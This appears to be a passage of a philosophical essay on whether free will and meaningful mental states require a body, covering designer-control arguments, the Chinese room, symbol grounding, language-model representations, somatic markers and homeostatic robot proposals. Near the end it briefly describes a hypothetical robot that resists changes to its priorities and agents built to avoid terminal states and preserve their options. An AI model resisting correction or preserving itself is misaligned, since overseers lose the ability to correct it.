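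List denies that free will requires unpredictability, since his own choice of drink is predictable and still up to him. Sanchis's switch also weakens causal control. When the switch is triggered, an agent that intends to walk can end up driving, so the second counterfactual is no longer reliably true. Sanchis quotes a simpler proposal by the computer scientist John McCarthy, in which one part of a deterministic system works out the possible actions and their consequences and another part picks the most preferable. The delivery robot works this way, and its estimate controls its route more reliably than the intentions of Sanchis's agent control how that agent travels. Neither proposal requires a living body, and Sanchis says that an ordinary computer program could make the random choice.

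### Whether programmers take the robot's freedom away

Many people would say that the delivery robot goes round the hill only because someone programmed it to. One version of this objection is that such machines act only when a person tells them to. The philosopher Sven Nyholm, whom List mentions, thinks we should describe their agency as a collaboration in which humans start and supervise what the machines do. List replies that a system can exercise free will while it is making choices, even if it waits for instructions the rest of the time, like an animal that hibernates. A drone that patrols a coast for months and responds to threats nobody listed in advance would also show some initiative.

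In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) raise a more serious version of the complaint. They notice that whenever a philosopher names a capacity that robots lack, roboticists reply that they can build it into the next generation. So they grant, for the sake of argument, that robots could have every capacity that responsibility requires, including consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. They still doubt that these robots would be responsible for their actions, because engineers gave the robots those capacities.

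Hakli and Mäkelä base this argument on Mele's view that responsibility can depend on how an agent came to be the way she is. Mele describes a woman who has worked hard to become exceptionally nice. One night, without her consent, manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer, and the next morning she acts on them. She seems not to be responsible, even if she now has the same values and capacities as a killer who developed them over many years. If so, the mental-state claim is false, but her body does not make the difference, since it is the same as it was the day before.

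Mele's own condition may not apply to a new robot. Under that condition, an agent does not act freely if recent manipulation has replaced values that he was responsible for and that would have ruled out even wanting to do what he now does. A robot fresh from the factory had no earlier values to replace. Mele deliberately does not claim that a free agent must already have a history of acting. He discusses Athena, an imaginary being who comes into existence by magic with a full set of beliefs and values and the ability to give up any of them. He argues that if such a being is possible, she could be responsible even for her first action.

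Mele's "minutelings" are closer human counterparts to the factory robot. Scientists grow cloned human bodies, keep them unconscious for years, and then give each one a copy of a real person's psychological profile, including false memories. Each lives for at most a minute after waking, just long enough to make a morally important decision. Mele is agnostic about whether a minuteling is responsible for that decision. If it is, receiving a ready-made mind doesn't rule out responsibility. Otherwise, having a living human body isn't enough to make up for having received such a mind.

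Mele's 2006 zygote argument concerns a designer's control over a more ordinary human life. A goddess named Diana lives in a deterministic world and wants a certain event to happen in thirty years. She works out from the laws of nature exactly what kind of zygote, or fertilised egg, will bring it about, and creates that zygote in a woman named Mary. It grows into Ernie, a rational man with excellent self-control. Thirty years later, Ernie thinks carefully about what to do, acts on his decision and causes the event that Diana wanted.

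1. Ernie does not act freely, because of how Diana created his zygote.
2. In a deterministic world, there is no relevant difference between how Ernie's zygote came to exist and how any normal zygote comes to exist.
3. So nobody in a deterministic world acts freely.

Ernie has an ordinary human body, so anyone who accepts the first premise thinks a designer can take away a living human being's freedom. The same reasoning would apply to a robot whose designer had similar control. A compatibilist has to reject one of the premises. If she rejects the first, she accepts that a designed being can be free, and the fact that someone designed a robot is no longer enough to show that it isn't free. If she rejects the second, she has to explain why Diana's plan matters when natural causes with the same effects would not. She may find an explanation, but it would separate designed beings from undesigned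 ones and put Ernie in the same group as the robot.

Real programmers also have much less control than Diana. Chai and Railton give the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers argued that it got better as they removed human input. They gave it the aim of winning, but they didn't choose its moves. Learning reduces how much of a machine's behaviour its makers settle in advance, although it made no detectable difference to how free Nahmias's students thought robots were.

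Hakli and Mäkelä acknowledge part of this difference when they compare robots with groups such as corporations. A group's members control it for as long as it acts, whereas a robot can come to act without continuous human control. A critic could still object that the robot's makers chose its aims, but parents and teachers also deliberately influence a child's aims. Hakli and Mäkelä describe a soldier's son who takes on many of his father's values, becomes a mercenary, and later gives up almost everything he believed in to become a peace activist. They ask whether we could even imagine such a story about a robot. If we could not, the difference between the robot and the son would again be in their minds.

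### Whether the conditions leave out feeling

List argues that a being could in principle meet his conditions for free will (goals, alternatives and control) without any felt experience. A being could also have experiences without choosing or controlling anything. He accepts that the clearest examples of free agents, such as humans and other complex animals, may all be conscious, but he thinks that free will and consciousness need not go together.

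Nahmias and colleagues disagree, because they think nothing can matter to an agent that has no feelings. List deliberately defines his terms so that they leave this dispute open. Someone who thinks intentional agency requires consciousness can accept his three conditions and argue that no unconscious system meets the first, or she can add feeling as a fourth condition. Neither move refutes the mental-state claim, because a feeling is a mental state.

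## Whether a machine needs a body for its states to be about anything

List's first condition for free will requires beliefs and desires, which must be about something, as the woman's belief is about the wallet. The delivery robot stores a number that stands for its battery's charge, but a critic could say that the number stands for the charge only because engineers read it that way. If the critic is right about every machine, no robot could share the woman's beliefs and intentions, and premise 1 of the argument for the body is false. Some researchers think a machine's states could be about things if the machine had a body. This is a version of the indirect embodiment claim, and the kind of body they have in mind matters a great deal.

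### The Chinese room and the robot

The best-known argument that a program can't give a machine such states comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). The paper responded to work by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale, whose programs answered questions about simple stories. In one story, a man is served a burnt hamburger and storms out without paying. A person asked whether he ate it will say no, although the story doesn't mention this. Supporters of what Searle calls "strong AI" held that a computer that gave the right answers would literally understand the story.

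Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room. People hand him batches of Chinese writing, along with rules in English for matching the characters by their shapes. Unknown to him, the writing includes a story and some questions about it, and the characters he hands back are answers. He eventually follows the rules so well that his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. He concludes that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding or for intentionality.

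Some critics reply that the man is part of a larger system, which also includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The system would then be part of him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. This answer is weak, because a part of a person can have properties that the person lacks. Searle's better point is that nothing in the system connects the Chinese word for "hamburger" with hamburgers.

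Other critics proposed to supply this connection by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera to see and arms and legs to act. Searle notes that this reply already concedes that thinking involves more than manipulating symbols, because it adds causal relations with the outside world. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some of those he returns move the robot's limbs, but he doesn't know this. In the coffee shop, he might receive one string of characters when the camera pointed at the wallet and return another that closed the robot's hand around it, without knowing that there was a wallet.

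This answer is flawed because the man inside the robot is only a component. A nerve cell in the woman's visual system responds to the edge of the wallet without knowing anything about wallets, and that doesn't mean she can't see the wallet. The first string of characters depends on the wallet whether or not the man knows that it does. The string may need more than a causal connection to be *about* the wallet, but the man's ignorance doesn't show that the robot lacks whatever else is needed.

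Searle thinks brains produce intentionality through their biological causal powers, so his view does not require arms and legs. He treats it as an empirical question whether other materials have the same powers, and allows that Martians with quite different brains might have intentionality. He denies that simulating every nerve cell would be enough, since a set of water pipes could have the same formal structure. On this view, Monroe's cyborg, which has a human brain in a mechanical body, could keep its beliefs, while Shepherd's machine Sal could not have any just by running a program. Searle's view could therefore separate humans from robots, but he does not say which causal powers matter or how anyone could test whether a chip has them.

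His argument is also mostly about understanding a language, which free will may not require. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions that a sophisticated robot could possibly have a dog's level of consciousness, beliefs and desires without understanding any natural language. Searle would not accept this of a robot that merely ran a program. But List finds it plausible that great apes have free will, so a robot that does not understand Chinese might still meet his first condition.

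### Grounding symbols in perception

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (1990) tries to explain how symbols could get a meaning of their own. He imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every character leads only to more characters, and Harnad thinks that having all of Chinese literature would not help. A system that only manipulates symbols is in the same position. Its symbols have meaning for the people who interpret them but not for the system.

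Harnad's solution starts from the senses and has three steps.

1. *Iconic representations* are internal copies of the patterns that objects produce on the senses, such as the shapes that horses cast on the retina. By comparing these copies, a system can tell two horses apart, but it can't yet tell which shapes belong to horses.
2. *Categorical representations* keep only the features that reliably distinguish horses from things such as mules and donkeys. The system must learn most of these features from experience, and Harnad suggests that a neural network could do this. It can then attach the name "horse" to the right things.
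3. *Symbolic representations* combine names that the system has already grounded. If it has grounded "horse" and "stripes", it can represent a zebra as a horse with stripes, and recognise one the first time it sees it.

A robot with a camera could presumably ground "wallet" in this way. "Stolen" would be more difficult, because a stolen wallet looks like any other. Harnad thinks a system could build the rest of a language by combining grounded names, but it is hard to see which visible features would together define ownership.

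Harnad concentrates on the senses and sets movement aside, although he expects it to be just as important. His proposed "Total Turing Test" does include movement. A system passes if it can handle and identify objects and use words as well as people can. Harnad thinks such a system would be grounded, but does not claim this would guarantee subjective meaning.

Researchers still disagree about whether proposals of this kind succeed. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) mentions a paper by Luc Steels whose title says the symbol grounding problem has been solved, but the survey calls the problem ill-posed. *How the symbol grounding of living organisms can be realized* (2015) argues that none of the many proposed solutions seems to explain how a machine's states could really be about anything.

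In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) object that connecting a word with a sensory image only connects one representation with another. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people perceive and do from birth. A neural network that learned to predict these recordings would connect "dog" with the sight and sound of dogs, but its training would have taught it only to continue recordings. This objection isn't entirely fair to Harnad, who says that categorical representations are connected to objects causally and by a history of interacting with them. Coelho Mollo and Millière defend similar conditions.

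### Skill without inner descriptions

Dreyfus doubted that skilled action depends on inner symbols. He and his brother Stuart described how people learn to drive. A beginner follows rules, such as changing gear at a certain speed, but an experienced driver responds to the sound of the engine and the feel of the road without consulting a rule. Dreyfus thought much of what people know is a bodily readiness to respond to situations, so AI researchers were wrong to try to write it down as a long list of facts.

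Brooks came to a similar conclusion by building robots. In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), he argued that a robot does better by continually checking the world than by maintaining an internal model of it. One of his laboratory's robots, Herbert, collected empty drink cans. One part of its control system drove it towards tables, and another lined it up with anything shaped like a can. The arm began to reach when the wheels stopped turning, without a message from either part that it had found a can, and the hand closed when something broke a beam of light between its fingers.

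If Dreyfus and Brooks are right, a body makes many inner descriptions unnecessary, so there is no need to explain how those descriptions get their meaning. But doing without descriptions works best for things within reach. The woman may wonder whether the wallet's owner will come back, which means thinking about someone who isn't there. She can also compare taking the wallet with leaving it before she does either. People often praise and blame each other for choices that involve such thoughts, and Herbert's way of finding cans doesn't explain how anyone has these thoughts.

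Brooks's examples were robots, so they can hardly show that robots lack the kind of body intelligence needs. Dreyfus later criticised these robots for responding only to fixed features of their surroundings and not to changes in what those features meant.

### Whether human concepts depend on the senses

Some theories of concepts would rule out human-like thought in anything without senses and muscles. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou, for example, proposed that people think with "perceptual symbols", which come from experience. Coelho Mollo and Millière explain that, on this kind of theory, the concept of football is intrinsically connected to representations of kicking, seeing the pitch and hearing someone strike the ball. A strong version holds that concepts consist only of such representations, so a chatbot with no experience of seeing or moving could not have human concepts.

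The action-sentence compatibility effect was one of the best-known pieces of evidence for such theories. Arthur Glenberg and Michael Kaschak asked people to show whether a sentence made sense by moving a hand towards or away from their bodies. They reported in 2002 that people responded faster when the movement matched the sentence, such as a movement towards the body after "Art gave you the pen". This suggested that understanding the sentence involved preparing the movement it described.

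In a preregistered study, Morey and colleagues (2022) tried to replicate one version of the effect in 18 laboratories. None of the laboratories found a reliable effect, and the combined estimate was close to zero. Glenberg and Kaschak both took part, so a misunderstanding of the method is unlikely to explain the result. The result removes important support for the strong theory but does not refute it, because people might use motor states to understand sentences without this making their hands any faster.

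People born blind provide a more direct test, because they can't have concepts made of visual experience. *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim and colleagues, 2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow. But the two groups reasoned about colour in much the same way. Both thought that two bananas or two stop signs were more likely to share a colour than two cars, and they gave similar explanations. In an earlier study by Marina Bedny and colleagues, blind people also understood verbs of sight much as sighted people do. For example, they distinguished a brief peek from a long stare.

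People can learn a great deal about colour and sight without seeing, but it doesn't follow that they could do this without any senses. A blind person has held bananas and ridden in cars, and can understand descriptions of colour partly through words she has grounded in touch, hearing and movement. Harnad could say that she learns about yellow as others can learn about zebras without seeing one, by combining words she already understands. A system that learns only from text has no words grounded in the senses to start from.

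### States about the world without a body

In *Language Writ Large* (2024), Harnad applies this distinction to chatbots, contrasting direct grounding through the senses and movement with indirect grounding through words. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller use a thought experiment, which Coelho Mollo and Millière discuss, to argue against purely verbal learning. A superintelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two castaways, learns the statistical patterns in their messages, and begins to answer in their place. The octopus has no connection to the things the messages describe, so when it sends the word "coconut", the word seems to have meaning only for the castaway who reads it.

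Coelho Mollo and Millière think the example is misleading, and that some language models can have states about the world without a body. They draw on philosophical theories of representation for two conditions a state must meet to be about something. It must carry information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected it because it carries that information. The second condition explains how a state can be wrong. For example, evolution selected certain nerve cells because they detect edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

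People write about the world they live in, so text carries information about it, and a language model can pick up this information indirectly. Coelho Mollo and Millière compare this with how most people learn about enriched uranium, which they have never seen but can still think about. They argue that fine-tuning can meet the second condition. In fine-tuning, people rank a model's answers, and further training makes highly ranked answers more likely. When people rank truthful answers highly, training can favour internal states that carry correct information about the world.

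The uranium example doesn't fully answer Harnad, because people who have never seen uranium have at least seen metals and rocks. In a 2026 post about the published version of their paper *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that a language model's complete dependence on people's contact with the world makes it substantially different from living things.

When people fine-tune a model by ranking its answers, they can only reward what they believe to be true, so training might select states that track their opinions rather than the facts. Developers can partly avoid this by giving models tasks whose results a computer can check, such as writing code that passes a test. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of grounding matters but argues that the grounding problem remains unsolved.

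Another worry is that their conditions are too easy to meet. In a comment on the post, Wojciech Kryszak points out that engineers also tune ordinary industrial controllers until their internal states guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that a controller's states have very simple content, since they don't think such states require understanding or a mind. The delivery robot's estimate might also have simple content. Its designers included the gauge because it carries information about the charge, and a faulty gauge makes the estimate wrong. That would answer the critic who says the number is about the charge only because engineers read it that way, but it wouldn't show that the robot has beliefs as rich as the woman's.

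### Beliefs and models of the world

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reject the argument that language models can't have beliefs because developers train them only to predict the next word. They point out that evolution selected humans for survival and reproduction, and that humans have beliefs because keeping track of the truth helped. Keeping track of the truth might also help a model predict text, but they don't think anyone has shown that models keep track of it. Researchers had trained programs to determine from a model's internal states whether it took a sentence to be true. Levinstein and Herrmann found that these programs often failed on simple negations of the sentences they had learned from.

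Board games provide clearer evidence that predicting text can produce states that track something beyond the text. Othello-GPT was trained only on written lists of moves in the game Othello, and researchers found that it had formed an internal representation of the board. Coelho Mollo and Millière report in their post that such representations affect what these models do. This matters because a pattern that a model never uses is not much like a belief.

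Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, reported a similar result for a general language model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When they asked the model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, it internally represented Texas before answering "Austin". When they replaced the Texas representation with one for California, it answered "Sacramento". The company was studying its own model, but the experiment is persuasive because changing the internal state changed the answer as one would expect.

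Other results suggest that good predictions don't always come from a good model of the world. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets. The model predicted the orbits well, but it did not apply Newton's laws when they adapted it to new physics problems. It seemed to rely on shortcuts that worked only for particular tasks. So some language models probably have states about some parts of the world, and researchers have to check case by case.

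### What a robot body adds

Connecting a language model to a robot may not be enough to make the model's states be about the world. SayCan is a robot that follows spoken-language instructions such as "bring me an apple". Its language model breaks the instruction into steps, such as finding the apple and picking it up, and a separate system moves the robot. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so its internal states would stay the same even if the robot always dropped the apple. They therefore think the body adds nothing to what these states are about.

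Coelho Mollo and Millière contrast this with an agent that learned the names of unfamiliar objects in a simulated room. When it looked at an object, it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". It then had to pick up a dax on request, and it got a reward when it succeeded. They have little doubt that the agent's states are about the objects in the room. The agent had only a simulated body, so learning from the results of its actions is what mattered.

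Physical robots now learn in a similar way. In their post, Coelho Mollo and Millière mention Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these models on combinations of images, language, movements and information about the position of the robot's body. Training preserves at least some of the models' internal states because they help the robot choose successful actions. A state that helps a robot close its hand around a cup is plausibly about the cup.

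This argument is about how developers train the models, though, and isn't based on measuring what the models represent. Nikita Kachaev and colleagues measured this in *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) and found that simply training a vision-language model to control a robot made its visual representations worse. Adding a body can therefore change what a model represents, but not necessarily for the better. For example, a model that learns to grasp cups may become worse at recognising things it never has to grasp.

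### Robots, chatbots and humans

The table compares the main proposals about what it takes for a state to be about something.

| Requirement | The woman | A robot that learned by acting | A chatbot that learned from text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Words grounded in the system's own perception** | Yes | Yes, for things it can recognise | No |
| **States that carry information, with a history of selection for carrying it** | Yes | Yes | Probably, after suitable training |
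| **The causal powers of a brain** | Yes | Not just by running a program | Not just by running a program |

If sensors and action are enough for grounding, many robots already have it. The first requirement would then separate robots from chatbots but not from humans. The second may not even exclude chatbots. Someone who says robots lack free will because their states aren't about anything needs a stricter requirement, such as Searle's, and evidence that robots fail to meet it. Searle's requirement concerns the brain, so a human brain in a mechanical body would still meet it.

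A robot might also have a state about the wallet without the wallet mattering to it. Botelho and colleagues distinguish what a symbol refers to from how important that thing is to the system. They argue that a program can recognise such importance if it sees itself as having goals. They have built programs that observe their own actions and learn which goals those actions seem to serve. They call the resulting concerns "cold" because the program has information about what helps or hinders its goals but doesn't feel anything about it.

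## Whether caring about one's choices requires a body that can be harmed

The programs that Botelho and colleagues built can detect when something threatens their goals, but they don't care when it does. Nahmias and colleagues think that a being that cared about nothing would lack free will, however cleverly it behaved. Some neuroscientists and roboticists think that a being can care about what happens only if it has a body that can be harmed. Together, these two views imply that free will requires such a body.

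1. An agent has free will only if the outcomes of its choices can matter to it.
2. Outcomes can matter only to an agent that can feel emotions.
3. An agent can feel emotions only if it has a body whose condition can go well or badly for it.
4. Present robots have no such body.
5. So present robots do not have free will.

In this argument, the body matters only because it makes guilt and fear possible. If a robot could feel these emotions without a vulnerable body, the first two premises would give no reason to deny that it is free. The argument therefore supports the indirect embodiment claim.

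### Why free will might require feeling

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt first explained freedom in terms of desires about one's own desires. On that view, a woman who takes a wallet does so freely if she wants the money and also wants that desire to move her to act. He later gave more weight to caring. He thought that a free agent can endorse or reject her own motives and guides her conduct by what is important to her.

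The philosopher Chandra Sripada describes a care as a basic motive, which a person has for its own sake and which gives rise to many of her other desires. She wants to keep it and would feel a loss if it changed. Her emotions also depend on how well the thing she cares about is doing. Suppose the woman steals to pay for her daughter's medicine. She wants the money because she cares about her daughter, and she will feel relief if the girl recovers and despair if she doesn't. Sripada holds that people are morally responsible only for actions that express their cares.

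P. F. Strawson, Galen Strawson's father, explained responsibility in terms of the emotions people feel towards each other, which he called reactive attitudes. The owner of the wallet, for example, resents the woman for taking it, and would have been grateful if she had returned it. Strawson thought that people are responsible when it is appropriate to respond to them with these attitudes. Nahmias and colleagues take his account to suggest that we hold others responsible only if we think they can feel such emotions too.

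The first two premises draw on all three philosophers. On this view, a free agent must be able to feel satisfaction when a choice serves what she cares about, and disappointment or suffering when it doesn't. She probably also has to foresee these feelings while she decides. For moral choices, she needs emotions such as guilt, shame and gratitude.

This requirement has to be about what an agent is able to feel, because people are responsible for some things they do without feeling anything. A man who forgets to help his friend move house may feel nothing at the time, but his friend can still blame him for not caring enough.

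Critics can reject the first premise. Dennett imagined creatures without consciousness that could evaluate themselves rationally and respond when people gave them reasons, and he suggested that freedom depends on exactly these abilities. List's three conditions don't mention caring either. Other critics might accept the first premise but reject the second. Sripada defines cares by the role they play in a person's psychology, and something might play much of that role without feeling anything. If a robot looked after a child, dropped every other task when the child was in danger, and resisted attempts to change its priorities, a functionalist could say that the child mattered to it.

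Nahmias and colleagues reply that the satisfaction and suffering are part of caring. Sripada doesn't say that caring requires felt experience, but they think he takes it for granted, since it is hard to imagine sadness or joy that nobody feels. The second premise is plausible for that reason, though it rests on an intuition that a functionalist may not share. The students in their experiments tended to link emotion with free will, but, as explained earlier, those results don't show that the link is real.

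### Damasio's somatic markers

The third premise is that emotion needs a body. *The somatic marker hypothesis and the possible functions of the prefrontal cortex* (Damasio, 1996) sets out the neurologist Antonio Damasio's influential theory of how the two work together. The theory began with patients who had damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the front of the brain. They did normally on tests of intelligence, memory, language and logic, and they still knew how people are supposed to behave. But they had trouble planning a working day and choosing suitable friends, and their decisions often lost them money and social standing. They also showed and felt less emotion in situations that would once have moved them. Damasio inferred that this loss of emotion contributed to their bad decisions.

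On his hypothesis, emotion normally guides decisions in three steps.

1. A person meets a certain kind of situation and has an emotional response to it, which includes changes in her body such as a faster heartbeat. The ventromedial cortex stores a link between the two.
2. When a similar situation comes up, this link reactivates the bodily response, or the pattern of brain activity that normally represents it.
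3. The reactivated pattern marks an option as good or bad. She can then drop some options quickly and think carefully about the rest.

If a shopkeeper once caught the woman stealing, for example, the thought of reaching for the wallet might make her stomach sink before she works out her chances of getting away with it. That sinking feeling is a somatic (bodily) marker. A marker can also bias her choice without her noticing it.

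A marker doesn't always require a change in the body. In what Damasio calls the "body loop", the heart, gut or muscles change and the brain registers the change. In the "as if body loop", the brain skips the body and produces the pattern it would have if the body had changed. Damasio thinks the body loop came first, both in evolution and in each person's development, but people may now use the "as if" loop more often.

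The "as if" loop is a problem for the view that each emotion requires an actual bodily change. A defender of the third premise could reply that the brain's patterns still represent a living body and that the brain first acquired them from one. But this reply places the body in the history of a person's emotions and leaves open whether a brain or a machine that acquired the same patterns another way could feel the same emotions.

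Damasio's hypothesis also concerns how signals about the body guide decisions, which is a different question from the one the third premise raises. He accepts that people make many everyday decisions without feeling anything. The hypothesis could be true even if some beings without bodies have emotions.

### The Iowa Gambling Task

Damasio's research group at the University of Iowa tested the hypothesis with a card game. According to *Brain Neural Underpinnings of Interoception and Decision-Making in Alzheimer's Disease*, players start with $2,000 and try to make as much money as they can by drawing 100 cards from four decks. They aren't told how many cards they will draw. Every card wins money, but some also carry a loss. The table shows the first ten cards of each deck, as *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) describes them.

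| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | $100 | Five, from $150 to $350 | $250 down |
| **B** | $100 | One of $1,250 | $250 down |
| **C** | $50 | Five of $50 | $250 up |
| **D** | $50 | One of $250 | $250 up |

Antoine Bechara, Damasio and two colleagues reported their best-known results in *Deciding advantageously before knowing the advantageous strategy* (1997). Healthy players at first preferred decks A and B, which pay more per card, but gradually moved to C and D. Patients with ventromedial damage kept choosing A and B. The researchers also measured the players' skin conductance, which rises when arousal makes people sweat slightly. Healthy players began to show this rise before they drew from a risky deck, but the patients didn't. The researchers concluded that unconscious signals steered the healthy players towards the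 good decks before they knew which decks were good.

Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, challenged that conclusion. They suspected that the players had known more than they had revealed in answer to the Iowa group's vague, open-ended questions. They asked 20 players the original questions and asked another 20 to rate each deck, explain their ratings, and estimate what they would win and lose on average. Answers to the detailed questions showed that players knew enough to choose well much earlier than the Iowa group had reported. The players may therefore have chosen the good decks simply because they knew these were better.

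Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin responses. They also thought that emotion could help people act on what they consciously know. This reply is reasonable because some of the patients in the 1997 experiment eventually realised which decks were risky and still chose them. *Emotion, rationality, and decision-making* similarly argues that some critics wrongly assume somatic markers must be unconscious or must replace reasoning. Still, Maia and McClelland removed the most striking evidence for the hypothesis, which was that healthy players seemed to choose well before they knew why.

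Chiu and colleagues later found a pattern in Maia and McClelland's data that neither side had predicted. In 100 draws, players in the two groups took an average of 27 and 22 cards from deck B but about 14 from deck A, although the two decks lose the same amount overall. Deck B loses money on only one card in ten, so the players seem to have chosen decks more for frequent wins than for long-term results. The groups still drew about 59% and 64% of their cards from the good decks, so Chiu and colleagues' suggestion that people may have no far-sighted strategy at all in such conditions seems too strong.

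The patients' results are the most relevant to free will, because someone who knows that a deck is bad and keeps choosing it may have less control over her choices than other people do. This suggests that emotion helps humans control their choices. But the damage was in the patients' brains, and the rest of their bodies could still be healthy or ill, so the experiment can't show that emotion requires a body that can be harmed. It also doesn't show that every agent needs emotion to choose well, since a simple program could keep a running total for each deck and soon avoid A and B.

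### Emotion with less feedback from the body

A better way to test the third premise is to study people whose brains receive less information from their bodies. In the nineteenth century, William James and Carl Lange held that emotions come from sensing changes in the body, so that a person feels afraid because her heart is pounding. If they were right, people who lose most of the information from their bodies should feel much weaker emotions.

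The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* calls the evidence against bodily responses having an important role in producing emotions "rather overwhelming". It treats Damasio's hypothesis that bodily feedback influences decisions as a weaker version of the James–Lange theory that bodily feedback creates emotions.

Two studies of the Iowa task suggest that even decisions may depend less on bodily feedback than Damasio thought. In 2001 North and O'Carroll found that people with spinal injuries in the neck, who have lost most of the feeling in their bodies, did about as well on the task as uninjured people. Heims and colleagues found a similar result in 2004 in patients with pure autonomic failure, a disease of the nerves that regulate functions such as heart rate and sweating.

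These patients still had other sources of feedback, because a spinal injury leaves intact the nerves of the face and the vagus nerve, which connects the brain with the heart and gut. They had also lived with normal feedback for years, so their brains could have learned to use the "as if" loop. And all of them had living bodies that could be healthy or ill, which is all the third premise requires. The results count against the view that people need signals from the whole body every time they feel or decide something, but they don't refute the premise.

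Much of the body's feedback seems unnecessary for free will. A woman who can't feel or move anything below her neck has fewer ways to act, but most people wouldn't say she is less responsible for a cruel remark.

### Breathing and the timing of voluntary movements

Bodily processes can also affect when people act. In *Breathing is coupled with voluntary action and the cortical readiness potential*, Park, Barnoud and colleagues (2020) asked 20 people to press a button whenever they liked, roughly every 8 to 12 seconds. Of the 20, 19 tended to press it while breathing out. So did 30 of the 32 people in a second experiment, who also used a dot moving round a clock face to report when they had first felt the intention to press. The link remained in a statistical test that allowed for breathing out taking longer than breathing in.

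The link between breathing and button presses disappeared when people had to press as soon as a green dot appeared, so it seems to be specific to movements that people start themselves. Their heartbeats made no difference. Nearly all of them said they had not noticed any connection between their breathing or heartbeat and their button presses.

Park and colleagues also reported a link between breathing and the readiness potential, a slow build-up of electrical activity in the brain that begins a second or more before a self-chosen movement. Some scientists have taken this activity as evidence that the brain starts to prepare an action before the person consciously decides to act. If breathing drove the activity, the body would seem to be involved in the decision itself.

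*No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase* (Jeay-Bizot, Chishti and colleagues, 2026) shows that this second finding was probably a mistake. The readiness potential is strongest just before a movement, and people tend to move while breathing out. Measurements taken during out-breaths therefore came more often from just before a press, when the signal was strong anyway. The original method produced a link even in simulated data that contained none. When Jeay-Bizot and colleagues grouped the presses by the stage of breathing at which each occurred, the link disappeared. The original data were about 4.7 times more likely if breathing made no difference to the signal than if it did. For new data from 17 people, the figure was about 3.3.

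They did confirm that people tend to press the button while breathing out, but the effect was small, less than 5% on their measure. They also point out that breathing may not influence the timing at all, because getting ready to move could instead change people's breathing.

Even if breathing does influence the timing, we learn little about free will from that. Nothing depended on when people pressed the button, and the experiments didn't involve reasons or a choice between right and wrong. The woman might reach for the wallet as she breathes out, but her breathing doesn't explain why she takes it. If a ventilator set the rhythm of her breathing, she would be no less free. Engineers could build a robot whose air pump slightly affected when it moved, but nobody would think this gave it free will.

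### Robots with something to lose

Some researchers accept that emotion depends on a vulnerable body and want to build machines that have one. In 2019 Kingson Man and Damasio proposed, but did not build, robots based on homeostasis, the process by which an organism keeps its internal conditions within the range it can survive. They suggested soft materials with built-in sensors, which would let a robot detect damage across its surface. A robot that had to protect such a body might acquire something like feelings, and so care about what it did.

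Damasio also co-wrote a more formal proposal, *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues, 2025). It uses reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from the results of its actions. The agent has sensors, a policy that selects actions, and actuators that carry them out. In most simulations, nothing that happens to the agent can damage these parts. In this proposal, the parts belong to the environment, so events there can change them. For example, a simulated robot's camera might become less accurate each time the robot hits something, or its motors might weaken as its energy runs low.

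They then define several terms.

- A *terminal state* is one that the agent cannot leave, whatever it does.
- *Integrity* is the agent's ability to avoid terminal states.
- *Vulnerability* is the extent to which changes to its sensors, policy or actuators make a terminal state more likely.
- *Empowerment* is, roughly, how much influence the agent's actions have over what happens later.

In the simplest case, where each action has only one possible result, the standard measure of empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different states the agent can bring about. If the delivery robot has enough charge to reach any of eight addresses, its empowerment is log₂ 8 = 3 bits. With enough charge for only two addresses, it is log₂ 2 = 1 bit. With a flat battery, the robot stays where it is whatever it tries to do, so its empowerment is log₂ 1 = 0 bits. An agent that tries to keep its empowerment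 high over a long period therefore has a reason to avoid terminal states and anything else that narrows its later options.

Christov-Moore and colleagues use this framework to explain emotion, suggesting that good and bad feelings are based on an agent's predictions about its own integrity. A prediction that things are getting worse would be negative, and if the agent couldn't quickly fix the problem, the resulting stress would lead it to revise its model of the world or its behaviour. They also expect such agents to care about others. An agent that depends on its neighbours preserves more of its own options by protecting them, and it may come to treat reliable partners as part of itself.

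They ran no experiments but cite simulations by other researchers. In one, an agent that tried to keep its possible future paths as varied as it could went straight to food when its energy was low and explored when it wasn't. In another, two agents each had to keep their internal condition stable to survive. Seeing its partner's condition wasn't enough to make an agent help, and it did so only when the researchers made that condition part of its own drive.

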